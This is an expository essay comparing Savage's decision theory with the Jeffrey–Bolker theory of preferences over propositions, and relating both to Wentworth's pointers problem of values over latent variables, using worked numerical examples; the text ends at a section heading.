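# What preferences range over: Savage's framework, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, and the pointers problem

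## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. Any version of it must specify what preferences compare, and the two best-known versions differ on this. In the theory the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent ranks acts, and utility belongs to their consequences. In the theory the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, the agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and each proposition has its own desirability. The difference may matter most for an agent who cares about things it can only infer.

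John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want), described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about how things actually are, not just about what they believe. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not get what she wants from a convincing fake smile. Yet happiness, trees and other people are entities in her own model of the world. Her values do not take a complete physical description of the universe as their input, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and some of the entities in her model may not exist. So her values seem to depend on the world and not on her model of it, but she can state them only in the model's terms.

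Wentworth took the name "pointers" from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who commented that describing the problem as a direct conflict was new. The conflict might come from the habit of treating utility as a function that needs inputs. If so, a theory that attaches value to propositions could remove it. But the conflict might also remain under such a theory and only look different.

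### Preference, utility and credence

A preference is a comparison between two prospects, where a prospect is whatever the agent compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Decision theorists usually assume that the agent can compare any two prospects and that her preferences are transitive, so this traveller also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

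Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, but most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. This difference affects what preferences can range over. If preferences are judgements, a person can prefer that a stranger on another continent be happy even though nothing she ever does will affect him.

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants something. The traveller's ranking of the three cities fixes only the order of their utilities. To find how far apart they are, one can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the two utilities weighted by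 their chances, is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Bangkok therefore has utility 3/4 too. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If Amsterdam were given utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4.

Outside lotteries, nobody gives the agent the odds, so she has to use her own credences, the probabilities she assigns to things. Suppose a woman owns an old oak that may be rotting inside. She has credence 0.6 that it has no fungus, 0.3 that it has a fungus that treatment would kill, and 0.1 that it has a fungus that nothing will kill. A sound tree is worth 10 to her and a rotten one 0, and the treatment costs her 2. If she treats the oak, her credence that it will end up sound is 0.9, so her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If she leaves it alone, her expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An expected-utility maximiser therefore treats the tree.

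### Propositions and latent variables

A proposition is something that can be true or false and that the agent can entertain, such as "the oak is sound". Philosophers often identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, though the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not require possible worlds. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not". If it contains "the oak is sound" and "the oak comes into leaf in April", it must also contain "the oak is sound but does not come into leaf in April". Two logically independent propositions generate an algebra of sixteen propositions, including one that is always true and one that is always false.

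A latent variable is a quantity in an agent's model of the world that she infers rather than directly observes. The owner sees leaves and bark, hears a dull sound when she knocks on the trunk, and infers the rot. Strictly, she infers the tree as well, since only light reaches her eyes. Wentworth adds that the raw data do not generally determine the values of such variables, since even a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who revises credences exactly as probability theory requires, could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

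Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, lists practical reasons for including a latent variable in a model. The model may fit the data at least as well as one without the variable, have a shorter description, or run faster. None of these advantages guarantees that the variable stands for something that exists. But an agent whose model contains the variable treats it as a further fact about the world, and she may come to care about that fact. Her preferences then depend on a variable that was included because it was convenient for prediction.

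### Wentworth's agent and the pointers problem

To show the problem without the complications of human psychology, Wentworth uses a simple model agent. It has a causal model, a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects and never looping back. Most of the variables are latent. Its utility u is a function of the variables, which one can write together as X, and it picks the action a that maximises

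E[u(X) | do(a)],

the utility it expects if it brings a about. (The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to the news that a has happened.) The agent also stands outside the world it models, so there are no puzzles about how a mind could contain a model of itself.

In the oak example, the variables are the infection, the treatment, the soundness of the wood and the look of the leaves. Utility depends on the treatment and the soundness, and the leaves matter only as evidence. If the owner sells the house next year, she may never learn whether the tree was sound, and so never learn how much utility she got. That doesn't make her reasoning defective, because expected-utility theory requires her to have an expectation of u but not to learn its actual value.

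She doesn't need to compute u in full either. Wentworth's agent works out parts of its model only when it needs them, and to choose well it only needs to know how utility changes with the variables its action affects. It can therefore value the happiness of people it has never thought about. Suppose the owner also gets utility w if a certain stranger in Mumbai is happy. Her credence that he is happy is 0.8 whatever she does about the oak. If w is 0, treating the oak scores 7 and leaving it scores 6. If w is 100, the scores are 87 and 86. The difference is 1 in both cases, so an observer would learn nothing about w from any number of her choices about oaks.

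Wentworth concludes that behaviour leaves utility severely underdetermined, even for a perfect reasoner. Choices depend on the agent's estimates of its latent variables, so we cannot tell from them where those estimates are wrong. We also cannot tell from them how much the agent values things it cannot influence. Asking the owner to choose between imaginary options that do affect the stranger would help, but we would then be relying on what she would prefer in situations that may never arise, rather than on what she does.

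The agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It has no biases and makes no mistakes with probabilities, so human irrationality cannot be the cause of the problem. I think this is the most useful feature of the set-up.

The pointers problem is to say what the latent variables in this agent's model correspond to outside it. To the agent, these variables feel like things in the world. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model of the world, correspond to them, if any do. The other question is what such a correspondence consists in, so that someone else could act on it. Wentworth argues that until someone solves the problem, asking whether the agent's values are "actually satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object.

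The problem becomes practical when someone else, such as an AI system, tries to help the agent. If the helper uses the agent's model, it inherits the agent's errors and may predict badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables on which the agent's utility depends. Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. For example, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, whereas "perpetual motion machine" probably refers to nothing.

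Later work has made some progress on the correspondence between two models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but use different latent variables. They give conditions that guarantee that one agent can express its latents in terms of the other's. A helper could use such a translation to work out which of its own variables to attend to. The translation would not by itself show that either agent's variable stands for something real, since both agents could be making the same mistake.

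Demski distinguishes several related problems: amplifying values that people cannot properly evaluate, identifying values from limited evidence, handling a mismatch between two ontologies (the sets of things and distinctions that agents use to model the world), and keeping a helper from manipulating the people whose values it serves. He reads Wentworth as concerned mainly with the ontology mismatch and partly with amplification.

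### Two places to put value

Savage separates belief from desire. A state fully describes the relevant matters that the agent does not control, and a consequence is what happens to her when she performs an act in a given state. An act is a function from states to consequences. For the owner of the oak, the states are the three possibilities about the fungus. Treating the tree yields "sound tree, bill paid" in two of them and "rotten tree, bill paid" in the third. She has credences in states and utilities for consequences, and the value of an act is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by her credences. If her preferences meet Savage's conditions, they fix her credences uniquely and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The conditions require her to rank every function from states to consequences, including many that no one could perform. Demski points out that an agent's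 actual choices cover far less than this ranking.

Jeffrey and Bolker use only one kind of object, the proposition. Examples are "the oak is sound", "I treat the oak" and "it rains in April". The owner can have a credence in each and a desirability for each, provided she does not regard it as impossible. The desirability of a proposition is how good she would expect things to be if it were true. An act is a proposition that she can make true. She can therefore rank "the oak is sound" above "the oak is rotten" without considering any act that would bring either about. A drawback of this theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that her preferences generally do not single out one set of credences, and two sets that fit them equally well may differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

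Wentworth's agent is closer to Savage's picture in one respect, because its utility function takes a complete assignment of values to variables, much as Savage's takes a fully described consequence. Wentworth's puzzle begins with the question of what this function's inputs are. A follower of Jeffrey and Bolker can reply that the agent doesn't need such a function. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues along these lines that an agent can evaluate propositions without evaluating whole worlds, and that tables and chairs then have the same status as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from experience.

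Given that reply, the owner can value the soundness of her oak without first having a formula that computes it from particle positions. But a botanist who wants to help her but classifies wood diseases quite differently still has to decide which of his propositions matches "the oak is sound". A reviewer of Demski's post objected that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution to the problem of ontology, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent constructs propositions or how their desirability should change with observation.

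### Three questions for every case

The disagreement is easier to assess in small cases if we ask the same questions about each one. The questions below are the criteria for this comparison, though none of the writers above proposes them as a set.

1. Can the agent state the value within the framework?
2. Can her preferences reveal it?
3. Does the framework determine what would make the valued proposition true?

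The owner's concern for her oak passes the first test in both theories. Savage can include the tree's soundness in the consequences, and Jeffrey can treat it as a proposition. The answer to the second question depends on which preferences count as evidence. Her choices about fungicide are some evidence of how she values the oak, but not of how she values the stranger in Mumbai. A complete ranking of hypothetical prospects would reveal a good deal about both.

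A decision theorist may object that decision theory was never meant to answer the third question. It concerns whether an agent's attitudes cohere, and they can cohere even when she is wrong about what exists. This is a fair defence of decision theory, but it does not help the botanist, who has to know what would count as success before he can choose a treatment on her behalf.

The claim that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory dissolves the pointers problem therefore means that the third question no longer needs an answer once value attaches to propositions. If a helper must still answer that question before acting, the move to propositions has only restated the problem.

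## The omelette: Savage's acts, states and consequences

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrates his framework with an omelette. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, still unbroken, may be rotten, and he must either use it or waste it. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without inspecting it. These three acts and the two possible states, that the egg is good or that it is rotten, give six consequences. The consequences in the table are Savage's, but the utilities in brackets are added for illustration.

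| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Suppose the man's credence that the egg is good is 0.8. The expected utilities are then:

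- bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6
- throw away: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2

He should use the saucer. If his credence were above 7/8 he should break the egg straight into the bowl, and if it were below 1/3 he should throw it away. So someone who knows his utilities and sees him reach for the saucer can conclude only that his credence is between 1/3 and 7/8. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that when there are finitely many events, preferences usually limit the probabilities and utilities without fixing them.

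### The general theory

In Savage's terms, the world is whatever the person is uncertain about, which could be one egg or the whole history of the universe. An event is a set of states. If S is the set of states and C is the set of consequences, an act is a function f from S to C, and f(s) is its consequence in state s. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act.

With six consequences and two states there are 6² = 36 such functions. The man in the kitchen has to rank them all, though he can perform only three. The other thirty-three include one that yields no omelette if the egg is good and a six-egg omelette if it is rotten. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, makes the requirement to rank every function a separate postulate and calls it the rectangular field assumption, a name he takes from John Broome.

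Savage lists seven postulates. The first requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires the person to ignore any states in which the two acts being compared have the same consequence. Suppose two acts both yield a plain five-egg omelette if the egg is rotten. If it is good, the first yields a six-egg omelette and the second yields a five-egg omelette and a wasted egg. The man prefers the first act, and the rotten state can't be the reason, since both acts have the same consequence there. So if both acts yielded no omelette at all in the rotten state, he should still prefer the first. With the numbers above, this change lowers the two expected utilities from 9.6 and 7.2 to 8 and 5.6, so the gap stays at 2.4.

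Many people violate this principle, and some stand by their choices after someone has shown them the conflict. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Lottery A pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. Lottery B pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people prefer A. Now let both lotteries pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Many of the same people switch to B. No assignment of utilities to sums of money yields both preferences, because the first requires

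0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second requires the opposite inequality.

One defence of the principle is that this description leaves something out. A person who gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 will feel regret, and one who gets nothing from a long shot may not. If these are different consequences, the two lotteries no longer agree where they seemed to, and the principle doesn't apply. Bradley thinks such defences give the principle some support as a requirement of rationality. But they make the theory harder to test, because an observer can't see which consequences the chooser has in mind.

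The third postulate, state-independence, requires a person to rank consequences in the same order given any event that he doesn't regard as certain not to happen. The man prefers one act to another given that the egg is rotten if he would prefer it once both acts were changed to have the same consequence when the egg is good. By the sure-thing principle, it doesn't matter which consequence that is. So if he prefers a five-egg omelette to none, he must also prefer it given that the egg is good, and given that it is rotten.

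In Bradley's counterexample, he prefers £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high. The obvious repair is to describe the consequence more fully, as "£100 while inflation is low". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that yields "£100 while inflation is low" even in states where inflation is high. The need for fuller descriptions conflicts with this assumption most sharply when the person cares about the state itself.

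The other postulates are more technical. The fourth says that the size or kind of prize shouldn't affect which event the man prefers to bet on. If he would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads when the prize is a bottle of wine, he should make the same choice for any other prize. The fifth says only that he isn't indifferent between all acts. The sixth says that if he strictly prefers one act to another, he can divide the states so finely that changing either act's consequence in any one part, even to something terrible, wouldn't reverse the preference. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

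Only some of these are supposed to be demands of rationality. Bradley reports that the philosopher Patrick Suppes regarded the fifth and sixth as structural conditions, which the proof needs but a reasonable person could fail to meet. The philosopher James Joyce adds completeness and the rectangular field assumption to the structural group. On his classification, having no opinion about most of the thirty-six acts is not irrational.

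### What the theorem establishes

Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy the postulates, there are a probability function P on events and a utility function u on consequences such that he prefers f to g exactly when U(f) > U(g), where

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s).

The sum runs over the states. (The sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, so for an act with finitely many consequences, one multiplies the utility of each consequence by the probability of the event in which the act yields it, and adds the results.) The theorem also establishes that P is unique and that u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

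The proof starts from bets, counting one event as at least as probable as another if the person would at least as soon stake a prize on it. The sixth postulate then allows these comparisons to be turned into numbers. Suppose the man's world also contains a wheel of fortune, which he thinks is equally likely to stop in any two arcs of equal length. If he is indifferent between staking a prize on the egg being good and staking it on the wheel stopping in an arc that covers four-fifths of the rim, his credence that the egg is good is 0.8. Once his probabilities are fixed, his preferences among gambles between better and worse consequences fix his utilities, much as the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam fixed the traveller's utility for Bangkok.

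The uniqueness of P rests on a convention, as Bradley shows. If we give the man a credence of 1/2 in each state of the egg, we can multiply every utility in the "good" column by 1.6 and every utility in the "rotten" column by 0.4. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has utilities 16 and 0, which average 8. The saucer has 14.4 and 2.8, which average 8.6, and throwing the egg away has 11.2 and 3.2, which average 7.2. These are the original expected utilities, and the same holds for all thirty-six acts. State-independence doesn't exclude the second set of numbers, because it constrains only the order of consequences within each state, and multiplying by a positive number preserves that order. P is unique only if we have already decided that a consequence has the same utility in every state. A man who thinks the egg is probably good may therefore have the same preferences as a man who gives it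 even odds but for whom the differences between consequences matter more when the egg is good.

### A guest who will not complain

Savage defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. Like the owner of the oak, the person may never find out which consequence he got, so the consequences in the table can include latent variables.

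Suppose a guest will share the omelette, and the man cares whether she is really satisfied. He has credence 0.5 that she is very hungry, whatever the condition of the egg. Only a six-egg omelette will satisfy her if she is very hungry, but any omelette will if she isn't. She is too polite to let him find out how hungry she is. Savage imagines a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, and handles the uncertainty by splitting each of the two states in two, according to the answer. The man can split the states in the same way, according to whether the guest is very hungry.

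Let her satisfaction be worth 10 to him, and let his credence that the egg is good now be 0.9. If he had no guest, breaking the egg into the bowl would be best, with an expected utility of 9 against 8.8 for the saucer. With the guest, the figures are:

- bowl: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18
- saucer: 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × (7 + 5) = 18.3
- throw away: 0.9 × (7 + 5) + 0.1 × (8 + 5) = 12.1

Each 5 is the value of her satisfaction multiplied by the 50% chance that a five-egg omelette will satisfy her. Breaking the egg into the saucer is now the best act because it guarantees an omelette, so a fact that the man will never observe has changed what he should do.

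His choices can therefore give some evidence of this value, whereas the tree owner's choices gave none about the stranger in Mumbai. The evidence is weak because a man who didn't care about the guest and had credence 0.8 that the egg was good would also use the saucer. Bets on the guest's hunger would help tell the two men apart, but nobody can settle such a bet if she never admits to being hungry. Savage's ranking includes acts whose consequences depend on her hunger, but an observer would have to ask the man how he ranks them.

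Savage later described consequences more narrowly. In reply to a 1971 letter from the economist Robert Aumann, he wrote that a consequence is "in the last analysis an experience", as Bradley reports. If so, the framework can't represent the man's concern for his guest, since his own experience is the same whether she is satisfied or hungry but too polite to say so. Savage wanted the value of a consequence to be independent of the state, but Bradley doesn't think the remark achieves even that. Bradley generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has just died. The book's broader definition works better for an agent whose preferences are about latent variables.

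Even on the broader definition, the theory takes the function from states to consequences as given. A second cook who wants to help but thinks about guests in terms of calories and blood sugar is in the same position as the botanist with the oak. From the man's complete ranking, and the convention that utilities don't vary with the state, the second cook could learn that satisfying the guest matters ten times as much as avoiding a dirty saucer, but not which blood-sugar readings count as her being satisfied. Savage's framework therefore leaves the third question unanswered.

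### Small worlds and the grand world

Each state in a table like the omelette's covers many possibilities. Savage's example is a dozen eggs, one of them brown. For someone interested only in the brown egg, there are two states. In the world of the whole dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. A smaller world is a larger one with some distinctions neglected. A grand world is the other extreme, and its consequences specify everything that matters to the agent.

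Savage thought using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, so one might wish to use the grand world every time. He also folded later decisions into earlier ones, so that "Break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is a single act. Taken to the limit, this approach would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of his life, in light of every possible state. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People who use his theory therefore have to use small worlds, and they need some assurance that analysing a decision in a small world leads to the same choice as analysing it in the grand world.

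With credence 0.9 that the egg is good, the bowl has the higher expected utility in the two-state table without the guest, but the saucer does in the four-state table with her. This mismatch is easy to repair. The man can average over her hunger and add 10 to the utility of every six-egg omelette and 5 to that of every five-egg omelette. But suppose she has been living off the same neglected larder that the eggs came from, so that his credence in her hunger is 0.5 if the sixth egg is good and 0.9 if it is rotten. A plain five-egg omelette is then worth 8 + 5 = 13 on average if the egg is good and 8 + 1 = 9 if it is rotten. The two-state table therefore cannot assign it a single utility. The four-state table avoids this problem because its states specify whether she is hungry.

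According to Bradley, Savage believed that his theory applies to a small world that is sufficiently like the grand one. In particular, acts must not affect the probabilities of the states, and the states must not affect the value of the consequences. In the larder case, the man must consider the distinction he left out to discover that the second condition fails. Savage had no full account of when a coarse picture agrees with a finer one.

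*Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986) raises a more basic problem than the choice of a table. Experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, and Shafer claimed that Savage's argument for the postulates relies on assumptions that these experiments had refuted. He was answering the many theorists who thought the violations didn't matter because the postulates are about how people ought to choose. In his view, people construct their probabilities, preferences and small worlds. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be convincing in some cases and not in others.

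The analogy seems good for the egg, since the man may know roughly how often eggs from that shop are bad, but less good for the guest's hunger, where he has no such record. Shafer's view also bears on whether preferences can reveal what someone values. If the man ranks the thirty-six acts only when someone draws up the table and asks him, the ranking is partly a product of the table, and an observer can't treat it as a record of values he had all along.

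### Acts that no one could perform

One function from states to consequences yields nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and an alien attack if it doesn't. Nobody could perform this act, but if both disasters are among the consequences, the rectangular field assumption requires the agent to rank it against going for a walk. That would be easy if she already had probabilities and utilities. With a credence of 0.3 in rain and utilities of −1,000 for nuclear war and −5,000 for the alien attack, the act's expected utility would be −3,800. But Savage derives these numbers from the ranking, so he can't use them to explain how she arrives at it. Gaifman and Liu observe that the man in the kitchen reasons in the opposite direction from the theorem, working out his preference between acts from how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing up.

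Constant acts cause a worse difficulty. Savage compares two consequences by comparing the acts that yield them in every state, so each consequence needs such an act. The constant act for "six-egg omelette" yields a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. This consequence is incompatible with the state, whereas nuclear war could break out on a rainy day. Gaifman and Liu accept that the man could imagine a miracle, but they object that he would have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities. They also describe a traveller who must assign a value to having arrived on a flight, or to something equally good, in the state in which that flight was cancelled.

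Savage replied to Aumann, as Bradley quotes him, that such acts serve "something like construction lines in geometry". One can say how attractive an act would be without being able to perform it. This seems a fair answer for the war and the aliens. Bradley's objection concerns cases where the consequence is incompatible with the state. Someone who buys life insurance may care a great deal whether the policy pays out while he is alive or after he is dead. If the consequence is "paid and dead", he must, under the theory, evaluate it in states where he is alive. Even if he could, Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require him to keep the same preference across all states.

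Latent variables increase the number of these acts. With the guest, the table has four states and nine distinct consequences, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 functions to rank instead of 36. Under one of them, a five-egg omelette satisfies her in every state, including those in which she is hungry enough to need six eggs.

Gaifman and Liu rebuild the theory so that it needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. Two are enough for Savage's method of deriving probabilities from bets, since the bets need only a better prize and a worse one. In the omelette example, the two acts could be getting a bottle of wine whatever the state of the egg, with utility 1, and getting nothing whatever the state of the egg, with utility 0. We then have to measure the utility of a consequence such as "six-egg omelette" without supposing that it could come from a rotten egg.

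They do this by keeping the consequence within the event where it can occur. Suppose the man's credence that the egg is good is again 0.8. One act yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. Another yields the wine if the egg is good and the wheel of fortune stops in a certain arc, and nothing otherwise. If he becomes indifferent between the acts when the arc is wide enough to give him an overall 0.6 chance of the wine, the omelette act is worth 0.6, and the omelette itself has utility 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. He never has to consider a miracle, and the method works for any consequence that some act yields with a probability above zero.

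Gaifman and Liu's theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage had considered such a restriction, noting that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond leaves finitely many possibilities, but he objected that the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is a philosophical foundation for personal probability and shouldn't be judged as applied mathematics. They argue that such a foundation only needs to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. They also drop Savage's requirement that all countably infinite combinations of events count as events, which Savage himself had found peculiar.

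Their agent must still rank a great many acts, because they keep Savage's assumption that one can cut and paste acts, following one act in some states and another in the rest. If one act led to nuclear war whenever it rained and another led to an alien attack whenever it didn't, the agent would have to rank an act that led to war in the rain and an alien attack otherwise. In the guest's case, their method removes the need to imagine five eggs satisfying her when she is very hungry, because it can measure the value of satisfying her using only states in which a five-egg omelette would do so. But those comparisons still involve prizes that depend on how hungry she is, and she is the only person at the table who knows that.

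## Good and bad news about a missing friend: the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

A man's friend vanished ten years ago. The man hopes that the friend is living happily somewhere, but he doesn't expect ever to find out, and nothing he does now can affect it. His credence that the friend lives happily is 0.3. This proposition has desirability 10 for him, and its negation has desirability −2. With the question open, the desirability of the world as it stands is therefore

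0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6.

One can think of desirabilities as the values of pieces of news. If the man learned only that the friend lives happily, he would expect things to be 8.4 better than he expects now. If he learned only that this is false, he would expect them to be 3.6 worse. Weighted by his credences, the gain and the loss are both 2.52, so they cancel.

"The friend lives happily" is a proposition about the friend, and in most of the ways it could be true, the man never hears the news. "I learn that the friend lives happily" is a different proposition, with its own credence and desirability.

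### The desirability of "A or B"

Suppose the man has credence 0.5 that the friend is dead, 0.2 that the friend is alive but unhappy, and 0.3 that the friend is alive and happy, and that these possibilities have desirabilities −4, 3 and 10. If he learned only that the friend is alive, his credences in the last two possibilities would stay in the ratio 2 to 3, so they would become 0.4 and 0.6. The desirability of "the friend is alive" is therefore 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2.

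The same reasoning works for any two propositions A and B that can't both be true. If P is credence and V is desirability, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) describes the result as the expected utility given that "A or B" is true. The table gives the figures for the friend.

| Proposition | Credence | Desirability | Credence × desirability |
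|---|---|---|---|
| alive and happy | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| alive but unhappy | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| dead | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| alive | 0.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| dead or unhappy | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 |
| any of these | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When propositions are joined by "or", the result's numbers in the second and fourth columns are the sums of the numbers for those propositions. Desirabilities can't be summed this way, because each is the number in the fourth column divided by the number in the second.

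The proposition "The friend is happy or dead" is different from a gamble between the two, such as a Savage act that makes the friend happy if a coin lands heads and dead if it lands tails. The man has no idea how a coin tossed today could settle the fate of someone who disappeared ten years ago. When he considers the proposition, he uses the credences he already has in the two possibilities, so he doesn't have to imagine such a coin.

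This difference allows a pattern of preference that Savage's theory excludes. Suppose the man has credence 0.001 that the friend is happy and will ring his doorbell tomorrow, and this has desirability 50. His credence that the friend is happy but won't ring is then 0.299, and its desirability must be about 9.9 for the happy cases still to average 10. The first possibility is much better news than the second. Yet "the friend is dead or will ring tomorrow" has desirability −3.9, whereas "the friend is dead or is happy but won't ring" has desirability 1.2. The first disjunction is bad news because learning it would make the man almost certain that the friend is dead.

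In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) says he would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars in the post than have fine weather next week. But he would rather learn that there will be nuclear war or fine weather than that there will be nuclear war or a billion dollars in the post. In Savage's theory, improving an act's consequence in some states while leaving the rest unchanged can't make the act worse. The same rule fails for statements joined by "or", because replacing one possibility with a better but less probable one makes the other more likely, given that at least one of them is true.

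### The algebra

In the full theory, the agent ranks every proposition in a complete, atomless Boolean algebra except the impossible one.

An atom is a possible proposition that the agent can't divide any further. The three basic possibilities in the table would be atoms if the man drew no finer distinctions. In an atomless algebra, he can always draw finer ones. For example, "alive and happy" divides into "alive and happy by the sea" and "alive and happy inland", and each of these divides again, without end.

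Broome explains the point of this condition with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how probable she thinks these outcomes are. If every proposition divides in this way, none has a value independent of the agent's beliefs, so none can serve as a consequence in Savage's sense. No member of the algebra can be a single possible world either, though worlds with utilities of their own might still underlie the propositions.

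Completeness means that the algebra contains the "or" of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that the two conditions are in tension. The easiest way to get a complete algebra is to take every set of possible worlds, but this includes sets with only one world, which are atoms. They describe an algebra that meets both conditions. Its members are the measurable parts of a line one unit long, and two parts count as the same if they differ only by a set of zero length. A single point has zero length, so it counts as the impossible proposition rather than an atom.

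### The axioms

The ranking must be complete and transitive, as in Savage's theory. This is a lot to ask of someone with infinitely many propositions to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could extend his existing preferences into a complete and coherent ranking.

The averaging axiom concerns two propositions, A and B, that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, he must rank "A or B" below A and above B. If he is indifferent between A and B, he must be indifferent among A, B and "A or B". Since the man would rather the friend were alive and happy than alive but unhappy, he must rank "alive" between the two. The axiom doesn't determine where between them it falls, because that depends on his credences, which are not yet part of the theory.

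Impartiality is harder to grasp. Suppose the man is indifferent between "the friend is happy in Lisbon" and "the friend is happy in Porto", both of which have desirability 10. To find out which he thinks more probable, we can join each of them to some worse proposition, such as "the friend is dead", and ask him to compare the results. If his credence in Lisbon is 0.1 and his credence in Porto is 0.05, then

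- "dead or happy in Lisbon" has desirability (−2 + 1) / 0.6 = −1.7
- "dead or happy in Porto" has desirability (−2 + 0.5) / 0.55 = −2.7

He prefers the first, because it leaves a better chance that the friend is happy. If he were indifferent, the two cities would have to be equally probable. The impartiality axiom requires that if this test shows two propositions to be equally probable with one choice of third proposition, it does so with every choice that is incompatible with both and that he doesn't rank equally with them. So if he were indifferent here, he would also have to be indifferent if we replaced "dead" with "alive but unhappy".

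This explanation assumes that the man already averages desirabilities according to his credences, which is what the axioms should establish. Broome calls this unsatisfactory but adds that Savage's fourth postulate, which uses bets to compare probabilities, has the same fault.

The last axiom, continuity, excludes sudden jumps in preference. Consider the propositions that the friend lives happily less than 10,000 km away, less than 15,000 km away, less than 17,500 km away, and so on, each step halving the remaining distance to 20,000 km. These propositions approach "the friend lives happily less than 20,000 km away". If the man strictly prefers this limiting proposition to some other proposition, then from some step onwards he must also prefer every proposition in the series to that other one.

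### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that if someone's preferences over a complete, atomless algebra satisfy these axioms, there are two functions, P and m, such that he weakly prefers A to B exactly when

m(A) / P(A) ≥ m(B) / P(B).

P is a probability function. The other function, m, is a signed measure, which means that it adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does but can be negative. In the table, it is the column of products. Desirability is the quotient, V(A) = m(A) / P(A), and the averaging formula follows because both m and P add up:

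V(A or B) = [m(A) + m(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Several pairs of functions can usually represent the same ranking, so the theorem is weaker than Savage's in this respect.

Every proposition in the ranking must have credence above zero. If B had credence zero, "A or B" would have the same desirability as A, and someone who preferred A to B would violate averaging. Broome reports Bolker's defence that a person can leave out of the ranking any proposition to which he gives no credence.

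The man can state his hope directly in this framework, since "the friend lives happily" is one of the propositions he ranks. Ranking it above the world as it stands reveals that hope. But someone else would have to ask him for the ranking, because none of his choices affects whether the friend is happy.

### Acts as part of nature

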